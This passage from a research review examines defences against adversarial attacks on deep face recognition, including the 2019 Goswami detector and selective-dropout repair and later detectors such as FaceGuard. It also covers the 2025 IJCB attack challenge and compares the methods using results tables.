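| LightCNN | MEDS | 10.9 | 15.8 | 19.7 |
| LightCNN | MBGC (8 KB) | 2.2 | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| LightCNN | MBGC (20 KB) | 2.5 | 6.2 | 10.5 |
| VGG-Face | PaSC | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
| VGG-Face | MEDS | 3.4 | 6.2 | 10.1 |
| VGG-Face | MBGC (8 KB) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| VGG-Face | MBGC (20 KB) | 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

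In every row, removing filters helps more than smoothing the image, and doing both helps most. This is the best evidence for the method because it shows that the gains do not come from the median filter alone.

The small effect of the median filter is a little surprising. A one-pixel line covers about five of the 25 pixels in a window, and the noise changes at most 18% of all pixels, or four or five in 25. Both leave most of the window intact, so the median should usually be close to the original brightness. But inside a solid black band, the median is black. The filter also blurs fine detail in the face, which may cancel part of its benefit, especially on small images.

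Goswami and colleagues did not try removing an equal number of randomly chosen filters, a test that would have shown whether the scores pick out the right ones. They also did not test other groups' repair methods, although their review of earlier work lists several that change only the image, such as JPEG compression and random resizing.

### How many filters to remove

The benefit depends on how much of the network the method removes. These are VGG-Face's repaired GARs for different numbers of layers (η) and fractions of filters (κ), with the median filter included:

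| Database | Filters removed per layer | One layer | Three layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS | 3% (κ = 0.03) | 34.1 | 38.6 | 40.1 |
| MEDS | 5% (κ = 0.05) | 35.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 |
| MEDS | 10% (κ = 0.1) | 36.9 | 41.2 | 37.5 |
| PaSC | 3% (κ = 0.03) | 19.7 | 22.7 | 20.3 |
| PaSC | 5% (κ = 0.05) | 20.4 | 24.8 | 19.1 |
| PaSC | 10% (κ = 0.1) | 20.8 | 19.3 | 18.7 |

With three layers, raising κ from 0.05 to 0.1 improves the result slightly on MEDS, from 40.6 to 41.2, but lowers it on PaSC from 24.8 to 19.3. The median filter alone reaches 19.4 on PaSC, so removing filters lowers the result in three of the nine settings there. Goswami and colleagues conclude that good photographs tolerate more removal and that poor ones need careful settings. An operator who receives both kinds would have to compromise or adjust the settings for each image. The setting chosen on the training faces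 transferred well, ranking best of the nine on PaSC and second best on MEDS.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests why removing more filters can make recognition worse. They took a VGG-16 network trained to recognise ten classes of small everyday images and multiplied the outputs of its 10% most sensitive filters by a factor below 1. Accuracy on clean images fell rapidly and collapsed at a factor of about 0.7. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen, less sensitive filters had little effect. So the filters that an attack disturbs most also seem to carry much of the information the network needs to answer correctly.

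Slight weakening did help. At a factor of 0.95, clean accuracy was about the same whichever group Zhang and colleagues weakened, but the network resisted attacks better when they weakened the sensitive group. At lower factors, the advantage reversed. Selective dropout sets the factor to zero, but it does so for fewer filters, in only a few layers, and on a different task, so the collapse at 0.7 may not carry over to faces. Goswami and colleagues did not test weakening the worst filters, but these results suggest it might work better than switching them off.

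### The repair fails against DeepFool

The results so far all concern visible distortions. For the nearly invisible attacks, the article gives repair results only for DeepFool against VGG-Face. Here Goswami and colleagues compared the original score with a variant based on the normalised inner product, which measures how similar two maps are in pattern, ignoring their overall size, and so avoids the bias towards strongly active filters. The table gives the GAR in percent.

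| Images | MEDS, 1% FAR | MEDS, equal error rate | PaSC, 1% FAR | PaSC, equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4 | 93.3 | 54.3 | 84.8 |
| DeepFool | 78.8 | 93.2 | 28.6 | 79.8 |
| Repaired, original score | 78.7 | 93.4 | 28.8 | 79.5 |
| Repaired, variant score | 79.8 | 93.8 | 29.1 | 78.0 |

On MEDS there was no damage to repair. On PaSC, DeepFool lowered performance by 25.7 points, and the repair recovered 0.2 points with the original score and 0.5 with the variant, or 1 to 2% of the loss. At the equal-error threshold, both versions left the network performing slightly worse than no repair. In the text, Goswami and colleagues use these results only to compare the two scores, and do not mention that neither restored recognition. In the abstract, they promise "effective countermeasures" without excluding attacks of this kind.

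One possible reason is that DeepFool disturbs different filters than lines and masks do. Zhang and colleagues found that random noise had an unusually strong effect on the third layer of their network, while the effect of a learned attack grew from layer to layer. When they aimed the learned attack at ten different wrong labels, the most disturbed filters were largely the same in the early layers but varied a lot in the late ones. A fixed list of late filters would therefore suit some attacks better than others.

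Training on the wrong kind of image may not explain the scores, though. In the 2018 paper, Goswami and colleagues mention a separate set of 1,680 faces for training the repair on DeepFool and universal perturbations. They do not say in the journal article whether they used this set for the DeepFool test. If they did, the repair failed even against an attack it had been trained on. Another possible explanation is that the detector missed many of the images, leaving them unrepaired, but they do not report how many it flagged.

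### New attacks and clean photographs

Goswami and colleagues state that the repair carries over to similar distortions, for example from lines to noise, but that "significantly dissimilar attacks" need further research. They give no figures for either case. The repair also depends on the detector first catching the attack, and the detector performs near chance on unseen attacks.

The tables do not show how much the repair harms recognition of clean photographs that the detector flags by mistake. Half of the images in each test were clean, so the repaired scores include any such harm, but combined with the gains on altered images. Where altered photographs are rare, nearly all of the flagged ones would be clean, and the harm to them could easily outweigh the benefit. The DeepFool results on MEDS are mildly reassuring, because those images were practically as easy to match as clean ones and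 the repair lowered their scores only slightly, if at all. Running the repair on an entirely clean database and measuring how far the GAR fell would have tested this directly.

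## Later robustness research, 2019 to 2026

After 2019, most research on defending face recognition dealt with nearly invisible attacks. Several groups cited the journal article, and one reran its detector. But black lines and bit noise seem to have received little attention until a 2025 competition used them as surprise attacks, and they did more damage than any other attack there.

### The group's own follow-ups

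In 2018 Akhil Goel and colleagues, including Agarwal, Vatsa and Richa Singh, released SmartBox, an open-source Python toolbox for comparing defences for face recognition. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* lists four detectors in SmartBox. Three come from other groups: Li and Li's filter statistics, adaptive noise reduction, and a method that learns the artifacts of attacks, presumably the one by Feinman and colleagues. The fourth is the SmartBox group's detector for universal perturbations, which applies an SVM to pixel values or to a compressed version of them. The Canberra-distance detector is not on the list, which may be one reason few others have rerun it.

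The group addressed the detector's weaknesses more directly in *DAMAD* (Agarwal, Goswami and colleagues, 2022; online 2021). They argue that existing detectors generally depend on the database, the network or the loss function (the quantity that training minimises). The 2019 detector depends on the network, because an SVM trained on VGG-Face's 20 distances cannot accept LightCNN's 13, and every new network needs its own set of average activations. The detector also performed near chance on unseen attacks.

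DAMAD (short for "database, attack, and model agnostic") combines an image's autoencoder embedding, the short vector from which the autoencoder rebuilds the image, with texture statistics computed from a convolutional network's activations. These statistics can describe local patterns that the 2019 detector lost by reducing each layer's activations to a single distance.

Agarwal and colleagues trained their detector, DAMAD, on one database, attack or architecture and tested it on another, which is the right way to check for the earlier detector's weaknesses. They used nearly 250,000 images from three face collections (Multi-PIE, MEDS and PaSC) and three general ones. The abstract describes the results as effective but gives no accuracies, so it does not show how much better DAMAD handles unseen attacks.

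### How other researchers described the 2019 article

*Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* sorts defences into those that alter the training or test images, those that change the network, and those that attach an external model. It places the 2019 article in the second group, but the article fits poorly there because the survey limits that group to methods that alter the network during training. Selective dropout acts only at test time, and the detector adds an SVM without changing the network.

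The survey also repeats two of the article's claims without the qualifications they need. It reports that deep networks lost substantially more performance than the commercial matcher, but whether this is true depends on how one measures the loss. It also says the detector keeps a high detection rate at low false-alarm rates, without mentioning the unseen attacks.

Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, called the article the most relevant earlier work on detecting tampered faces. They described its detector but did not run it. They objected mainly that Goswami and colleagues had studied only classification, where a network picks a name from a fixed list. This is true of the learned attacks, which were designed to change a classifier's label, but the article's recognition tests all used face verification.

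Their own detector resembles the 2019 one but keeps much more information. It works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and average each activation map at the end of each of 16 blocks, which gives one vector per block.
2. Measure the distance from each vector to a typical vector for each of 500 known people.
3. Pass the resulting 8,000 distances to a small neural network, which decides whether the image is altered.

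The distances show how the image's position changes from layer to layer. A normal face should move steadily closer to one person, while an altered face may start near one person and end near another. The 2019 detector cannot detect this change because it compares every face with the same average.

Massoli and colleagues reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen altered image than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On attacks from the training set, the best version of the detector averaged 0.96 when the attack aimed at a particular wrong person and 0.82 when any wrong person would do. The second kind is probably harder to detect because it stops as soon as the label changes, so it alters the image less.

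On an attack missing from the training set, the best results were 0.98 and 0.70. Results varied widely between versions. One version reached 0.98 when the attack was targeted but only 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when it was untargeted.

### Attacks designed for face verification

The unseen attack in that experiment, the deep features attack, changes a photograph until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of another person's photograph, while keeping every pixel close to its original value. Face verification uses these representations to decide whether two photographs match. When Massoli and colleagues used the attack for impersonation, the share of different-person pairs accepted as a match rose from 4% to about 93%. The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack, which is designed to change a classifier's label, did not reliably increase false matches.

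Later results support the suspicion that the 2019 article underestimates nearly invisible attacks. Goswami and colleagues used DeepFool and universal perturbations precomputed by the attacks' inventors, and they tested these on VGG because it was the only one of their networks for which such perturbations existed. An attack adapted to faces can be much more effective. In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) modified DeepFool to evade face matchers and tested it on ArcFace, a newer recognition network, where it reduced the genuine accept rate at 0.1% FAR from 99.8% to 36.2%. The two studies used different networks and photographs, so their results are not directly comparable.

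### An independent test of the detector

Deb and colleagues also reran the 2019 detector, as one of nine existing detectors that they compared with their own. They trained the nine on faces from a collection called CASIA-WebFace, both clean and altered by six attacks. They then tested each on 9,164 clean faces from the LFW collection and 9,164 altered ones per attack, so guessing would score 50%. In addition to DeepFool, the attacks were:

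- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, and PGD, which repeats it in small steps.
- AdvFaces, in which a trained network adds changes mainly around the eyes, nose and mouth.
- GFLM, which slightly warps the shape of the face.
- SemanticAdv, which edits an attribute of the face.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the 2019 detector and four other detectors. The "plain classifier" is a convolutional network that takes the image itself as input, a method Gong and others proposed in 2017.

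| Attack | 2019 detector | Massoli and colleagues (best version) | SmartBox | Plain classifier | FaceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.6 | 71.5 | 58.8 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| PGD | 91.3 | 76.4 | 62.5 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| DeepFool | 89.8 | 88.3 | 51.3 | 95.9 | 99.9 |
| AdvFaces | 76.5 | 75.4 | 54.9 | 92.7 | 99.8 |
| GFLM | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| SemanticAdv | 81.1 | 55.2 | 62.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
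| Mean | 79.4 | 70.1 | 56.8 | 97.5 | 99.8 |

The 2019 detector ranked third of the nine, behind the plain classifier and a 2020 detector by Agarwal and others. (The paper lists the 2020 detector's mean as 87.0%, but that detector's six scores average 82.3%. The printed figure appears to be its SemanticAdv score, copied by mistake.) On two other face datasets, CelebA and FFHQ, the 2019 detector averaged 74.7% and 80.0%.

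These results are moderately encouraging for the method, which works on other photographs and on attacks designed for faces, provided it has been trained on those attacks. But its performance on GFLM was close to chance even after training on it, while the plain classifier caught nearly every case. Deb and colleagues suggest that a recognition network's activations mostly represent who the person is and contain little that would reveal an alteration. The GFLM result fits this explanation well. A warped face is still a plausible face, so the activations may look normal even though the pixels contain traces of the warping.

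It is unclear how closely this rerun follows the original. Deb and colleagues write that they used the original authors' public code for every method, but the list of code links in *FaceGuard* omits the 2019 detector, and they do not say which recognition network supplied its activations.

They also left it out of their test on unseen attacks, the setting where it had been weakest. The other detectors did badly on that test. After training only on FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, both versions of the Massoli detector scored exactly 50% on GFLM and SemanticAdv, and the plain classifier did no better.

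The same test helps explain why adaptive noise reduction did so badly on unseen attacks in the 2019 article. In *FaceGuard*, which labels this method SmartBox, its scores are the same regardless of which attacks were in the training set. The drop in 2019 therefore probably came from the way Goswami and colleagues adapted the method.

FaceGuard avoids depending on known attacks by generating its own during training. One network keeps producing new alterations that stop a face matcher from recognising the person, while the detector learns to distinguish the altered faces from clean ones. A random input and a reward for variety prevent the alterations from becoming too similar. The detector never trained on any of the six test attacks, yet it missed only 46 of 54,984 altered faces and wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 clean ones. If one photograph in a thousand were altered, these rates would give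 about three false alarms for each altered photograph caught, compared with about 175 for the 2019 detector. However, none of the six attacks resembles a grid of black lines or bit noise.

### Repairing images instead of removing filters

Like the 2019 system, FaceGuard repairs only the photographs its detector flags. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) explain in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* that repairing clean photographs as well would cause many false rejections. FaceGuard uses a separate network to remove the alteration from the image, so the matcher stays the same, whereas selective dropout changes the recognition network.

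With this repair, ArcFace's average genuine accept rate under the six attacks rose from 34.3% to 77.5% at 0.1% FAR. Deb and colleagues also measured the effect on unattacked photographs, which Goswami and colleagues had not done. The rate there fell from 99.82% to 99.81%, while five other methods that clean the image lowered it to between 93.7% and 97.5%. The comparison did not include selective dropout.

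In *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022) discard part of the image. They treat a face as a sum of standard components, and a neural network chooses which ones to keep for each photograph, whereas selective dropout uses a fixed list of filters. Rebuilding the face from the chosen components should remove the most harmful part of the perturbation. The method needs no examples of attacks for training, and they also considered attackers who know about the defence.

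### Black lines and bit noise return in 2025

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB), with one track for detecting altered faces and one for recognising people despite the alterations. The teams received clean faces from CelebA and LFW, and versions altered by ten attacks. The organisers then tested the entries on a hidden set of good-quality photographs, similar to those in visa applications.

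The hidden set contained four attacks. Two, grid occlusion and most-significant-bit noise, match the 2018 distortions in name and description. The other two, SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, are newer variants of the fast gradient sign method, and PI-FGSM was also in the training data. The organisers computed the gradient-based attacks on a version of ArcFace, so these attacks had to work on other networks.

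Tremoço and colleagues give no source for the lines or the bit noise, and they do not cite the Goswami papers. They also do not report how many lines they drew or how many bits they changed, so their versions may be stronger or weaker than the originals.

In the detection track, the BioLab team won with a small convolutional network that works directly on the image. BioLab trained it to identify which of the ten training attacks had altered a photograph, and used the sum of its scores for all ten attacks to detect altered images. It missed 0.19% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean ones. BioLab's second entry, a variant of the same network, separated altered from clean images almost as well (AUC of 0.9992 against 0.9995) but wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones, largely because of its threshold.

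Grid occlusion was the hardest attack to detect. Team-Roma, which shared second place, had an AUC of 0.989 overall but 0.773 on grids, while BioLab and the next team stayed above 0.93. If the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, AUCs of 0.773 and 0.93 correspond to accuracies of about 70% and 85% at the equal error rate. The 2019 detector reached 54 to 58% on visible distortions it had not trained on. The photographs and training attacks were different, but this looks like progress.

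In the recognition track, both old distortions did more harm than the gradient-based attacks. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, and its last row shows each system's equal error rate on clean faces. Evasion attacks try to prevent a correct match, and impersonation attacks try to produce a false one.

| Attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent, first entry | Gradient Ascent, second entry | SaeidUCC |
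|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid occlusion (evasion) | 71.1 | 73.2 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| Most significant bit (evasion) | 81.8 | 99.95 | 99.95 | 95.0 |
| PI-FGSM (evasion) | 40.6 | 27.6 | 30.5 | 41.2 |
| SI-FGSM (evasion) | 14.0 | 20.8 | 21.9 | 41.3 |
| PI-FGSM (impersonation) | 19.8 | 13.9 | 14.1 | 46.8 |
| SI-FGSM (impersonation) | 6.1 | 10.9 | 11.2 | 47.1 |
| Equal error rate, clean faces | 4.1 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 39.2 |

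Grids succeeded against SaeidUCC's system 53.8% of the time, compared with 71 to 73% for the other three entries. The lower rate does not mean that the system resisted grids well, because it had an equal error rate of 39% on clean faces and would have rejected many of these pairs anyway.

Team-Roma won the track with a FaceNet model and a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Tremoço and colleagues attribute the team's good results against SI-FGSM to the blur. But they did not test the same model without it, and the team's entry was also much more accurate than the others on clean faces, so the blur may explain only part of those results. The Gradient Ascent team first restored the images with a much more elaborate network, but still failed against bit noise almost every time. None of the teams used a median filter, which would probably suit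 bit noise better than a Gaussian blur because isolated extreme values have little effect on it.

The 2019 article suggested that poor image quality makes the attacks more harmful. Lines did only moderate damage on the better photographs in MEDS, but in 2025 they usually succeeded even on visa-style photographs. The two measures differ because Goswami and colleagues altered only half of the images, and the 2025 lines may also have been denser. Still, good photographs alone do not seem to be enough protection.

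Grids are probably a greater danger than bit noise to a system that has both a detector and a recogniser. Bit noise does more damage, but the best detectors caught it almost every time, so the system could refuse those photographs.

### Citations and replications

Some later papers only cite the work. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), for example, lists the 2018 paper in its references. Ren and colleagues address the same problem but do not discuss the 2019 article in their review of earlier defences.

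The results of the 2025 competition support the finding that simple changes to an image can defeat deep face recognition, but the competition did not test the Canberra-distance detector or selective dropout. A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 paper that reruns either method, and no independent replication of the 2019 experiments on their original databases.
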